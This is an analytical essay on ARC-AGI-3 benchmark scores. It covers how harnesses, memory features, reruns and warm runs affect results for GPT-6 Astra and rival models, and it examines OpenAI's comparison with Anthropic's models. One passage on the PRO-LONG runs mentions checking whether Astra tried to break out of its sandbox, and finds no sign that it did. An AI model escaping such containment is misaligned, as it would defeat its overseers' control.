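In the Provider Adapter run at max effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level.

The score hardly reflects this, because the bonus for beating the baseline is capped. Astra's action counts are therefore better evidence of how well it played than the difference between 98.6% and 100%.

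Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that an AI might learn to solve the games but would still need many more actions than people, because it would have to explore more. This is still true of programs that try everything. But the leading models' results were closer to all-or-nothing. Once they understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do.

If Astra followed this pattern with the Standard harness too, it probably lost most of the 37 points on levels it never finished, and fewer on levels it finished slowly. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't give action counts for that run, and a model that keeps forgetting rules could also waste many actions rediscovering them.

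ARC Prize concludes that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" by its measure of action efficiency. That is right by this measure, but the conditions favoured Astra in one respect, because it could take its time over each move. The human participants had a time limit and earned nothing extra for using fewer actions, so they had good reason to click quickly and see what happened.

ARC Prize says in its summary that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human". This understates the achievement, because the baseline counts only people who finished the level. However, ARC Prize doesn't compare Astra with the most efficient players, so the result doesn't show whether Astra beat them.

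### The programs Astra wrote for tu93

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness by Fox and colleagues. According to Faisal, they won first place in the competition's paper track with an approach that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. In the PRO-LONG runs, Astra could write and run its own programs in a closed-off environment, and ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out.

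Astra made new tools for each game, including programs that read the board, tracked the game's state and searched for good sequences of moves. For some of the longer games, it wrote small software libraries.

The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote maze_solver.py, then added the rules for fighting in combat_solver.py and the patrols' movements in patrol_solver.py. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game. Such a check could have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, where it kept its mistaken teleport theory for a whole level.

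These runs aren't comparable with the human tests, because the human participants couldn't run code and had no scratch pad. Once Astra has written the rules of a maze into a program, the program can try thousands of routes without using any actions in the game. A person would have to imagine the routes or use actions to walk them. An action count from PRO-LONG would therefore make Astra look more efficient than people partly because it could test its moves in code first. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and its post gives no score for them.

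## Do other harnesses lift other models as much?

Other harnesses have lifted older models by more points than the Provider Adapter lifted Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official setup and 95% to 100% with several harnesses that outside teams built in 2026. But none of those teams has shown such a result on the unpublished games, and their harnesses give the model tools that the Provider Adapter doesn't.

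### Schema and its reruns

Zeng, Wang and colleagues released their harness, Schema, in July 2026. As *Tycho* describes it, Schema has the model treat each game a little like a scientist treats an experiment:

1. The harness records every move and its result in a log that nobody can edit afterwards.
2. The model writes a Python program that contains the rules as it currently understands them.
3. The harness runs the program against the whole log to check whether it reproduces everything that has happened so far.
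4. If it does, the model searches inside the program for moves that should win the level, and queues them.
5. If the real game then does something the program didn't predict, the harness cancels the remaining moves and the model corrects the program.

When more than one explanation fits the log, the model can also make a move whose only purpose is to tell them apart.

The team's self-reported scores were 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores come from the 25 public games. *Schema* notes that ARC Prize doesn't release the other games for general academic use, so the team couldn't have used them.

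Both scores combine two passes through the games. Opus 4.8 played all of them first. Fable 5 then replayed every game on which Opus had scored below 80, and the team kept the better result for each. Sol's score follows the same rule, with xhigh effort for the first pass and max for the second.

Such a rule can only raise a score. Suppose a system scores 100 on a game half the time and 40 the other half, so it averages 70 over many single runs. If it gets a second try after every 40 and keeps the better result, its average rises to 85, although it plays no better than before.

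It is hard to say how much the reruns added to Schema's scores. *Tycho* reports that PRO-LONG, the harness that keeps a searchable log of the game, went from 94.6% to 97.4% when its developers reran some of the games. Schema's gain with the Claude models may have been larger, because its second pass also used a different model. The 98.98% therefore isn't a score for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 alone, and it isn't comparable with ARC Prize's single-run scores.

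A high score doesn't require reruns, though. *Tycho*, whose harness also lets the model write the rules as a program, reports 100% for Sol with one run per game.

### NVIDIA's harness

The chipmaker NVIDIA announced its result on 21 August 2026 in a post titled *NVIDIA AVO Reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3* (AVO stands for Agentic Variation Operators). NVIDIA (2026) states in the subtitle that the project raised Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", and TNW repeated the comparison in September.

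The 30.2% is ARC Prize's score for Opus 5 on the 55 semi-private games, while AVO played the 25 public ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.68% with the official setup, a figure that *VISTA* calculates from ARC Prize's results for each game. The gain on the same games is therefore about 59 points instead of 70. Some of it may also come from the reasoning setting, because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 at high effort and NVIDIA used another setting.

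Later in the post, NVIDIA warns against reading the two numbers as a measure of AVO's contribution. According to an editor's note, NVIDIA changed the wording after publication to distinguish more clearly between the public and unpublished sets.

NVIDIA first used AVO for programming. In one project it ran for seven days, trying to speed up code for NVIDIA's chips. Two of its parts are meant to keep such long jobs on track:

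- **Persistent memory** stores earlier attempts, test results and reasoning, so the agent can continue where it left off when its context window fills up.
- **The supervisor** watches for an agent that is stuck or repeating itself, and can send it in another direction.

For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected this system to a new interface for the games, borrowing several ideas from VISTA, a harness from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The model received each frame as text, with no description of the rules. It finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, about 61% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. NVIDIA didn't test AVO without the memory or without the supervisor, so it's unclear from this result how much either one helped.

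The post gives no cost. For comparison, *Tycho* puts the list price of its own perfect run with Opus 5 at about $2,990, or $120 per game.

NVIDIA calculated the score with ARC Prize's official scorecard, but it doesn't report that ARC Prize verified the run. ARC Prize still listed Opus 5 at 30.16% in November. Getting AVO verified would also be difficult, because ARC Prize requires the full system to be open source. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* names public code as a key difference between its harness and NVIDIA's.

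### The size of the gains

These are the main results for which the same model also has an official score on the public games:

| Model | Official setup | Other harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | OpenAI's two settings: 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Schema, with reruns: 95.4% | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | VISTA: 99.0% | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Tycho: 100% | 86.7 |
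| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | VISTA, Tycho and AVO: 100% each | 59.3 |

Astra's gain of 37.2 points on the semi-private games is smaller than most of these, but Sol started much lower, so it had far more room to improve.

OpenAI's July harness, in the first row, is the closest match to the Provider Adapter because it had the same two features. Those features closed less than a third of the gap between Sol's 13.3% and 100%. The other harnesses closed almost all of the gap, but they changed much more than the model's memory.

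### The community leaderboard

ARC Prize has a separate leaderboard for systems like these. In its testing policy, ARC Prize promises a "light review" of each entry and tells readers to assume that it hasn't verified the score.

ARC Prize can verify an exceptional entry if its developers publish everything needed to run it, and if it finishes within 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000. ARC Prize then runs the entry on the semi-private games, where a harness that scored 100% on the public games would need at least 85% to meet the 15-point rule.

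The entries do vary. *Memento 3* (2026) took these results from the official scorecards of four systems on the leaderboard:

| System | Score | Games finished (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| NOOA | 85.1% | 19 |
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | 20 |
| DreamTeam | 38.1% | 6 |
| Continual Harness | 20.5% | 3 |

The systems don't all use the same model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. NOOA, a second NVIDIA system, scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while OPINE-World used Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison does show that an elaborate harness doesn't guarantee a high score.

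A scorecard also can't show what happened before the run. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* discloses that its runs that scored 100% were "warm", meaning the agent used lessons saved from earlier runs. In another run, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78% after receiving GPT-5.6's lessons. An agent with notes on a game is no longer working it out from scratch, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

### What happens when only one part changes

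The best evidence on how harnesses work comes from tests that keep the model the same and change one thing at a time. In the most detailed one, *VISTA* starts from ARC Prize's official setup and adds parts until Sol reaches 99%. All scores are for the public games, with Sol at max effort:

| Change | Score afterwards | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official setup, text grids | 13.3% | – |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.3% | 34.0 |
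| Looser limits on actions and time | 51.7% | 4.3 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% | 14.2 |
| Two files for notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1% | 4.2 |
| A store of all past frames that the model can search and enlarge | 94.1% | 24.1 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0% | 4.9 |

The largest gain came from showing Sol a picture of the board, which seems to contradict ARC Prize's view that the text format doesn't limit models. But when the MIT researchers put text grids back into the finished harness, Sol did about as well as with pictures. The format apparently matters a lot when the model has little else to work with, but hardly matters once the model can look up what it has seen.

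Pictures may also have helped Sol's memory. A picture takes about 308 tokens and a text grid about 4,000, so the same space holds many more frames as pictures. If this did help, part of the 34 points has the same cause as the gain from OpenAI's settings.

The gain from each part depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. The store of past frames might have added more than 24 points if it had come first, and less if Sol had already been close to 100%.

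Adding more machinery to a harness doesn't always raise the score. *Tycho* compares four ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to play. The model scored 88.49% when it decided for itself when to ask a second agent to build or repair a program that models the game's rules. When the harness ordered a repair after every wrong prediction, the programs became much more accurate, but the score was only 83.07%. A program can predict every frame correctly and still not contain the goal. The five-point gap could also be luck, since each method was run only once.

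Lencevicius also cites a test by a contestant in ARC Prize's competition, who started from the Duck, the harness that won the first interim prize, and added one layer at a time. Almost every layer left the score unchanged or lowered it, within the normal variation between runs.

The score also depends on the model. NVIDIA reports that with NOOA, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%, a difference of about 35 points in the same harness. NVIDIA credits NOOA's memory system with 11.8 points over ordinary notes in files. In VISTA, the open model GLM-5.3 Flash scored 66.93%, while Opus 5 scored 100%.

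The Provider Adapter also helps Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from another company. Lencevicius found that in ARC Prize's published runs at high effort, Gemini finished 9 of the 25 public games with the adapter and none with the Standard harness. Most of the difference arose late in the games. From the fourth level on, Gemini solved 63 of the 75 levels it reached with the adapter, but only 15 of 26 without it.

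### How these harnesses differ from the Provider Adapter

| Harness | Built for ARC-AGI-3? | Extra tools for the model | Official score on unpublished games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider Adapter | No | None | Yes |
| Schema | For unfamiliar environments, including these games | Writing and running programs | No |
| Tycho | Yes | Writing and running programs | No |
| VISTA | For visual tasks, including these games | Searching and enlarging old frames, reading pixels | No |
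| AVO | The agent no, its game interface yes | A coding agent with memory and a supervisor | No |
| Strands Agents | The toolkit no, its game software yes | Command line, text search, files | No |

Custom and general harnesses are hard to separate clearly. The MIT researchers also used VISTA, with few changes, on two collections of browser games and a set of visual puzzles, and it beat a minimal harness on all three. Strands Agents combined an ordinary toolkit with PRO-LONG's method for ARC-AGI-3 games, though it presents its result as proof of what the toolkit can do.

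The systems differ more clearly in their tools. With Strands Agents, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts for the 25 games, about 29 per game. Astra had no way to run scripts when it scored 99.9%, so that score depends more on the model's own reasoning than the scores of systems that run code do.

The third difference is the most important. Sol and Opus 5 both came out after ARC Prize had published the 25 games, and the MIT researchers acknowledge that the models may have seen the games in training. Developers can also adjust a harness between runs after watching it play. The *Tycho* team, for instance, says it used feedback from earlier runs to choose changes for later versions.

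Exposure to the games in training can't explain the gains by itself, because the same models did badly on them with the official setup. But a harness with good memory might help a model use what it partly memorized in training. Ruling that out requires testing these systems on games that neither the model nor its developers have seen.

Some evidence suggests that custom harnesses work on such games. The Duke University harness succeeded on one of two games its developers hadn't seen, and the winner of ARC Prize's 2026 competition reached 72.56% on unpublished games. Competition scores vary a lot, though, and Banwait reports 16.53% for his entry. These results don't show how close Schema or AVO would come to 100%.

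### Did the earlier models lack the ability?

Other harnesses mostly do not lift other models as much. GPT-5.5, however, scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in the spring and 50.2% on the public games with NOOA. The public games may be somewhat easier, but that can hardly account for a 50-point gap, since Sol's two official scores differ by only 5.5 points. GPT-5.5 could evidently work out many of these games with a better harness.

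The case is even clearer for Opus 5, which reached 100% with three quite different harnesses, VISTA, Tycho and AVO. One shows the model pictures, one has it write programs, and one gives it text and a long memory. With each of them, Opus 5 needed 57% to 61% fewer actions than people did. If the result had depended on one harness's particular design, the others should have done worse. All three combine a capable model with a reliable way to get back to what it has already learned.

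The low scores still reflect a real weakness. In the Standard harness, Sol could write notes in its replies but didn't find a way to keep its knowledge, and Astra kept its knowledge much better. Sol needed pictures, searchable records or programs to get beyond its score with OpenAI's two settings, and a model that needs such help is weaker in at least one respect than a model that doesn't.

A low score with the Standard harness therefore shows only that a model couldn't solve the games under those conditions. GPT-5.5 and its successors could work out at least some unfamiliar games, although in the spring many readers took the low scores to mean that the models couldn't work out any.

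## Which of the two scores is the fair one?

Which score is fair depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of how Astra works in OpenAI's products. The adapter is also closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next.

### ARC Prize's two questions

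ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the memory features its own provider built.

ARC Prize still believes "a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3" in the Standard harness, without the adapter. It thinks that harness gives a model all the information it needs, and that the model is responsible for deciding what to write down. On that view, a model that fails because it kept poor notes has failed at something a general intelligence should be able to do.

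On 3 September ARC Prize announced that it would report both results from then on and label each one clearly. Its testing policy is a little weaker and says only that it "may report" results from both. ARC Prize has since tested several newer models both ways, but its November list of results still mixed scores from the two harnesses without naming the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* said that official scores should measure systems that nobody had specially prepared for the test, "served behind a general-purpose API". It also expected good general ideas to move from harnesses into the companies' own APIs, just as chain-of-thought, the technique of having a model reason step by step, had moved from a harness around GPT-3 into OpenAI's model o1. Retained reasoning and compaction are now part of OpenAI's API too, so the adapter fits the paper's definition fairly well, even though ARC Prize planned in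 the spring to use no harness for official scores.

### Chollet's rule

In July, François Chollet barred harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 but accepted general API settings that are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark. The Decoder reports that he admitted this creates "a potential parity issue", because companies would use different settings. He considered that acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

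The adapter meets these conditions. But the rule is weakened by the fact that outsiders can't easily check what a company developed a feature for. A company could tune its compaction to preserve grid games especially well, then offer it to everyone as a general feature. There is no sign that OpenAI did this.

Parity also depends on technical details such as token limits, which could lower one company's score for reasons that have little to do with how well its model plays. ARC Prize's adapter used to limit Gemini 3.8 Flash's summaries to 8,192 tokens, and Lencevicius applied the same limit in his own variants of the harness. Three of his runs with those variants ended after Gemini used all the tokens on reasoning and returned an empty summary four times in a row. None of his runs with ARC Prize's adapter reached the limit, which ARC Prize later removed.

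### OpenAI's case for realistic conditions

OpenAI argues that a test should resemble real use, and that the model doesn't lose its reasoning after every step in ChatGPT or Codex. It therefore recommends comparing models only on tests that use retained reasoning and compaction. It adds that this wasn't the first low score on a public benchmark to result from a harness that dropped the reasoning.

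ARC Prize's minimal approach caused less trouble with its first two tests. Those were static puzzles, so a model could receive the whole task, reason about it and answer in one request. In ARC-AGI-3, one game may take hundreds of requests.

Having many turns isn't a problem in itself. In Lencevicius's tests, gpt-6-luna solved 399 of 400 artificial tasks spread over many turns when it kept its full history, and all 400 when the same material was in a single message.

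But OpenAI's argument doesn't cover all of its customers. OpenAI still advises developers to use its newer API instead of the "legacy" one and to retain reasoning, which suggests that some don't yet. For a developer whose software drops the reasoning, 62.7% may be the more realistic score. And ARC Prize wants to know how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, not to predict how well ChatGPT works, so the conditions for the human players matter more for its purpose.

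### People kept their thoughts between moves

The goal of ARC Prize's testing policy is to give people and AI "the exact same testing procedure", and the Standard harness falls short of it.

Liu and colleagues describe how a player learns a game as a step that repeats on every move:

(*a*ₜ, *W*ₜ₊₁) = Think(*W*ₜ, *T*ₜ)

Here *W*ₜ is what the player currently understands about the game, and *T*ₜ is the record of everything the player has seen and done so far. The player thinks about both, then chooses an action *a*ₜ and forms a revised understanding *W*ₜ₊₁, which is the starting point for the next move.

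The Standard harness loses any part of *W* that the model doesn't write down, and it eventually loses the oldest part of *T*. The adapter can keep both, though partly in condensed form.

People rely on both. In the game sc25, one participant suspected that a yellow pattern triggered teleportation, drew the pattern and checked where the character ended up. When the character later landed somewhere unexpected, the participant went back over earlier actions, tried other patterns and then suggested that the character's size might affect the result. This would have been much harder for someone who had forgotten why they drew the first pattern.

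Participants also took an average of 91 actions to recognise a rule after it first took effect. The Standard harness holds at most 42 frames, so a person with the same limit would sometimes have lost the relevant event before understanding it. However, models with elaborate harnesses took an average of only 24 actions, so the limit may hurt a good model less often. Thinking aloud may also have slowed the participants.

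ARC Prize could reply that its human testers had no scratch pad, whereas a model in the Standard harness can write exact notes and reread them. Astra recorded coordinates that few people would remember. The adapter can also exceed human memory, by preserving recent reasoning word for word. Neither setup reproduces the human test exactly, but I think the adapter comes closer, since people don't normally have to write down a thought to remember it a moment later.

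This also weakens ARC Prize's argument about a future AGI. A human tester who forgot every thought she hadn't written down would probably play much worse, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Although success in the Standard harness is impressive, a model's failure there is weak evidence that it can't learn unfamiliar games.

### Identical conditions can favour some models

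The Standard harness isn't completely neutral even for comparing models, because it favours those that happen to write their conclusions in their visible replies.

Lencevicius found a clear example in his artificial tasks. Even when he invited gpt-6-luna to take notes, its notes contained the necessary fact in only 21.5% of cases. It answered correctly in all of those cases, so it could use its notes, but it usually hadn't written down what it would need. Another model might reason no better and still score higher because it had learned in training to explain itself more fully.

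A model's readiness to guess also affects its score. Lencevicius gave the same tasks to Anthropic's small model claude-haiku-5-5, without inviting either model to take notes. Once the fact was no longer available, gpt-6-luna usually guessed and scored 7.5%, while the Anthropic model never chose an answer and scored zero. This difference is not evidence of which model had the better memory.

The same time limit can also affect models differently. In Lencevicius's runs with Gemini, the median time per request ranged from 51 to 176 seconds with the Standard harness and from 9 to 32 seconds with the adapter. Two of his four Standard runs reached the benchmark's 12-hour limit. The limit probably explains only a small part of the gap between the harnesses, because the gap shrank only from 63 points to 54 when he counted just the first 150 actions of each run. But a company with slow servers could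 lose points this way. ARC Prize's post doesn't mention whether any of Astra's games ran out of time.

The Decoder reports another dispute, over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, the July comparison would have been unfair to OpenAI, even though ARC Prize meant to treat everyone equally. The September version of the Standard harness sends back only visible text, which should prevent this inequality.

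Even intenex, the Hacker News commenter who criticised OpenAI's scorecard, called the original harness "unreasonably handicapped". That fairly describes its effect on some models, but the handicap is public and takes the same form for everyone. With the adapter, a higher score may come from a better model or a better memory service, and it is hard to tell which.

### Does hidden memory make the higher score less reliable?

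The adapter also makes it harder to study how Astra played. Liu and colleagues collected Astra's adapter runs along with those of other systems, but their counts of how successful models reason cover only VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World. They probably left Astra out because its runs contain too little readable reasoning.

Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, is disappointed as a scientist that so little is known about how Astra works. TNW raises a similar concern, that what a model can do and what outsiders can verify "are drifting apart".

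These are good reasons to want more openness, but they don't make the 99.9% score less accurate, because ARC Prize calculates it from the recorded moves.

A third kind of harness might avoid much of this conflict. The variant in which Lencevicius combined plain-text summaries with notes closed most of the gap for Gemini. The scores for the individual games were as follows:

| Game | Standard harness | Plain-text summaries and notes | Provider Adapter |
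|---|---|---|---|
| ft09 | 18.1% | 100% | 100% |
| sb26 | 5.4% | 100% | 100% |
| r11l | 6.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| cd82 | 6.9% | 41.1% | 73.0% |

ARC Prize could use such a harness with every company's models and read everything the model carried from one move to the next. The harness would still favour models that write good summaries, and the adapter did much better on cd82, where the plain-text run ended after Gemini returned four replies in a row without a usable action. These numbers are rough, with only one counted run per cell, but they suggest that a comparison can be fair without deleting the model's earlier context or hiding it.

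### What does OpenAI sell?

TNW argues that 99.9% is the score of "an assembled system", while "the thing on sale is a model". If so, a customer who buys access to Astra does not get the system that ARC Prize tested.

In the same passage, TNW concedes that the adapter uses documented API features that any developer can call. This rebuts most of TNW's criticism, since customers can use these features with the model they buy. The adapter's code is also public, though Willison's term for it, OpenAI's custom harness, may make it sound like private software.

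A model also can't play these games without some kind of harness, so the 62.7% is also the score of an assembled system, with a fixed prompt and a rule for deleting old messages. TNW's distinction would be more useful for harnesses that outside teams built for ARC-AGI-3, because their tools and instructions don't come with the model.

TNW is right that a developer doesn't get the complete setup automatically. Someone has to write the program that connects Astra to a task, make sure the program returns the earlier reasoning, and switch on compaction. A company that buys Astra and connects it to old software may therefore see worse results than it would expect from the 99.9% score.

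### Does it matter that OpenAI picked the best result?

Fortune (2026) raises the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or running a test under different conditions to get the highest score. OpenAI does publish the best result at any effort level, but for ARC-AGI-3 this adds only 1.6 points to the 98.3% average of Astra's six adapter scores.

Reporting the best result raises the lower score far more than the higher one. Astra's six results with the Standard harness average 44.7%, and ARC Prize's headline figure of 62.7% is the best of them. The 99.9% depends mainly on the choice of harness, and ARC Prize published the results for both harnesses.

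### Which score to use

The Standard score is better for ranking models, mainly because the adapter now leaves almost no room to tell strong models apart. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 all scored between 97.5% and 100% with it, while their Standard scores range from 49.8% to 81.2%. The adapter can still separate weaker models from these four, since Gemini 3.8 Flash finished only 9 of the 25 public games with it. A lead of a few points in the Standard harness may reflect better note-taking or luck, so it isn't strong evidence for ranking one model above another.

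The adapter score is more useful for predicting how well a product will work if the product keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. But it predicts performance only on tasks that resemble these games. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its broader Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither ARC-AGI-3 score, then, was a reliable sign that Astra would be far better at everything.

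To judge progress towards general intelligence, I would use the adapter score to compare Astra with people and the Standard score to see how well it manages without its usual memory. The people who set the human baseline never had to recognise what they were about to forget and write it down, although ARC Prize is right that a very capable model should be able to do this.

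## Did Astra beat Anthropic's models, as OpenAI said?

In OpenAI's own table, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, on 15 of the 17 tests with scores for both models. ARC-AGI-3 is not one of the 17, because no Fable model had an official score on it. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 above Astra overall and in coding.

### What OpenAI claimed

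OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and called it state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Sam Altman posted a similar list of fields in which OpenAI believed Astra was the world's best model, according to the Chinese launch report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026).

Neither statement names Anthropic. The comparison is in a table near the end of the announcement, with columns for Fable 5.1, the older Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Journalists described the comparison with varying accuracy. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. 李 wrote that Astra beat Fable 5.1 across the board in OpenAI's tests, but Fable 5.1 scores higher on two of them.

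In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) accurately wrote that Astra beat Fable 5.1 "on a wide range of tasks". But her first example was ARC-AGI-3, with scores of 98.6% for Astra (the score in OpenAI's draft), 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30% for Opus 5. The example doesn't include Fable 5.1, which a reader could easily miss.

### OpenAI's table

These are 13 of the table's 40 rows. A dash means that OpenAI gives no score.

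| Test | Field | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% | – | – | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% | 17.4% | 26.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 74.1% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.5% | 53.4% |
| Coding Agent Index | Coding | 67.0 | – | 67.2 | 68.1 |
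| Terminal-Bench Science | Science | 64.6% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| ExploitGym | Cybersecurity | 42.4% | 30.4% | 28.4% | 22.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | 99.9% | – | – | 30.2% |
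| Intelligence Index | Many fields combined | 61.2 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 63.1 |

OpenAI told Fortune that most tests have noise of a few percentage points. By that standard, some of Astra's 15 wins over Fable 5.1 are more convincing than others. Ten are by five points or more, but the other five, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, are by less than two and a half. Fable 5.1's two wins, on Humanity's Last Exam and the Intelligence Index, are both by more than four points.

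Astra's lead is most convincing in science, mathematics and professional work. OpenAI's claim that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date" is hard to defend with its own numbers. Astra leads Fable 5.1 on all five coding tests for which both have scores, but on three of the table's six coding tests, an older Anthropic model effectively ties with Astra, scoring slightly higher.

The table has no Fable 5.1 scores for computer use, the feature OpenAI promoted most. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model carries out tasks on a computer, Astra is 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5. Fable 5.1 may be missing there for a good reason, since OpenAI says it used the official settings for Claude's scores instead of the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.1. But on another test, BenchCAD, OpenAI did use Claude scores with Anthropic's modifications.

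OpenAI also had little time to test Fable 5.1, which 李 says was released on 2 September, the day before Astra. That may explain many of the blanks. Another reason, in three biology and chemistry tests, is that the Fable models refuse most of the questions.

### Different conditions for different models

The ARC-AGI-3 row has one of the largest gaps between Astra and an Anthropic model, but it is the least fair comparison because Astra's 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter and Opus 5's 30.2% from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra led by 32.5 points instead of almost 70.

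OpenAI discloses its changed settings in a footnote but doesn't mention there that Opus 5 and Sol ran without them. It took more care in one of its safety tests, where it gave every company's model the same generic harness "for a fair comparison" and left out the extra protections of its own products. Astra still did better than Fable 5.1 in that test, with a failure rate of 2.4% against 9.5%.

Some of the other rows have smaller differences in conditions:

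- **FrontierCode.** Astra received an additional instruction, similar to one in OpenAI's coding product Codex, which told it to avoid unnecessary files and follow the existing conventions. OpenAI says that it didn't optimise the instruction for the test. It doesn't mention giving Claude the same instruction.
- **ExploitGym.** OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models. It says this made little difference because they work fast. The scores in the Fable columns come from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.
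- **HealthBench Professional.** When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI had Opus 5 answer instead. Astra scored 63.4% on this test and Fable 5.1 scored 58.1%.

OpenAI discloses all of these differences, and using Mythos probably helped Anthropic's score. There is no sign that the differences created most of Astra's leads, but they mean that a lead of one or two points shouldn't count for much.

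### Why Fable has no score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize declined to run its unpublished games on Fable 5 because, under its terms, Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. In ARC-AGI-3, the prompts contain the games themselves, and ARC Prize doesn't let providers keep them.

Eligible API customers can use Astra without OpenAI retaining their data. Anthropic's terms didn't prevent ARC Prize from testing at least one Anthropic model, Opus 5, in July.

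The rule affected only some of ARC Prize's tests. ARC Prize lists scores for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on its older puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It may have worried less about those tests leaking because many models already scored close to 100% on them, but this is a guess.

The retention terms are probably also why Fable 5.1 has no score listed, though a short testing window could explain it too. ARC Prize's list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for many other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, so a missing score doesn't by itself show a dispute about data.

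The problem was resolved for later Fable models. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3, so Anthropic presumably agreed not to keep the prompts from that test. The entries for Fable 5 and 5.1 were still blank in late November, so nobody can make the comparison that mattered in September.

There is only indirect evidence of how Fable 5.1 would have done on ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the autumn. If Fable 5.1 fell between the two, its score could have been well below or well above Astra's 62.7%. It scored 90.0% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as Opus 5, which might suggest that it would also have scored close to Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-2 tests static puzzles, and Astra scored only five points higher there, although it was far ahead of Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

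In September, OpenAI could fairly claim that Astra had beaten every Anthropic model with an official ARC-AGI-3 score, but not that it had beaten Anthropic's best model. OpenAI didn't make that second claim in its table. On launch day, Willison called the 99.9% impressive and noted in the same sentence that the Fable 5 result was missing.

### What Artificial Analysis found

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests of AI models and combines the results into indices. On its Intelligence Index, Astra only matched Sol. Fable 5.1 scored about five points higher than both, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher than Astra. OpenAI included this unfavourable result in its table.

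According to Willison, Artificial Analysis labels Fable 5.1's score of 65.7 "max with fallback". This presumably means that another Claude model answered when Fable 5.1 refused a question, as in OpenAI's health test. If so, the score also belongs to a combination of models, though one that Anthropic's customers can use.

Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the index, despite large gains elsewhere. According to TNW, there were large changes in both directions behind the index score. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Astra's hallucination rate (how often it presents false statements as fact) was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. On long office-type tasks, Astra gained about 80 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons.

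But Astra lost roughly as many points on another set of tasks, which Artificial Analysis weights by economic importance. It also did worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's own test of finding items in texts of up to 512,000 tokens, but a model can find a passage without reasoning well about it.

In coding, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 67 points when it ran in Codex. Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored about the same, and Fable 5.1 led with 70. OpenAI's table leaves Fable 5.1's cell blank on this index. OpenAI did publish Fable 5.1's larger lead on the Intelligence Index, so the coding result may have been missing because it wasn't available yet, not because OpenAI wanted to hide a defeat.

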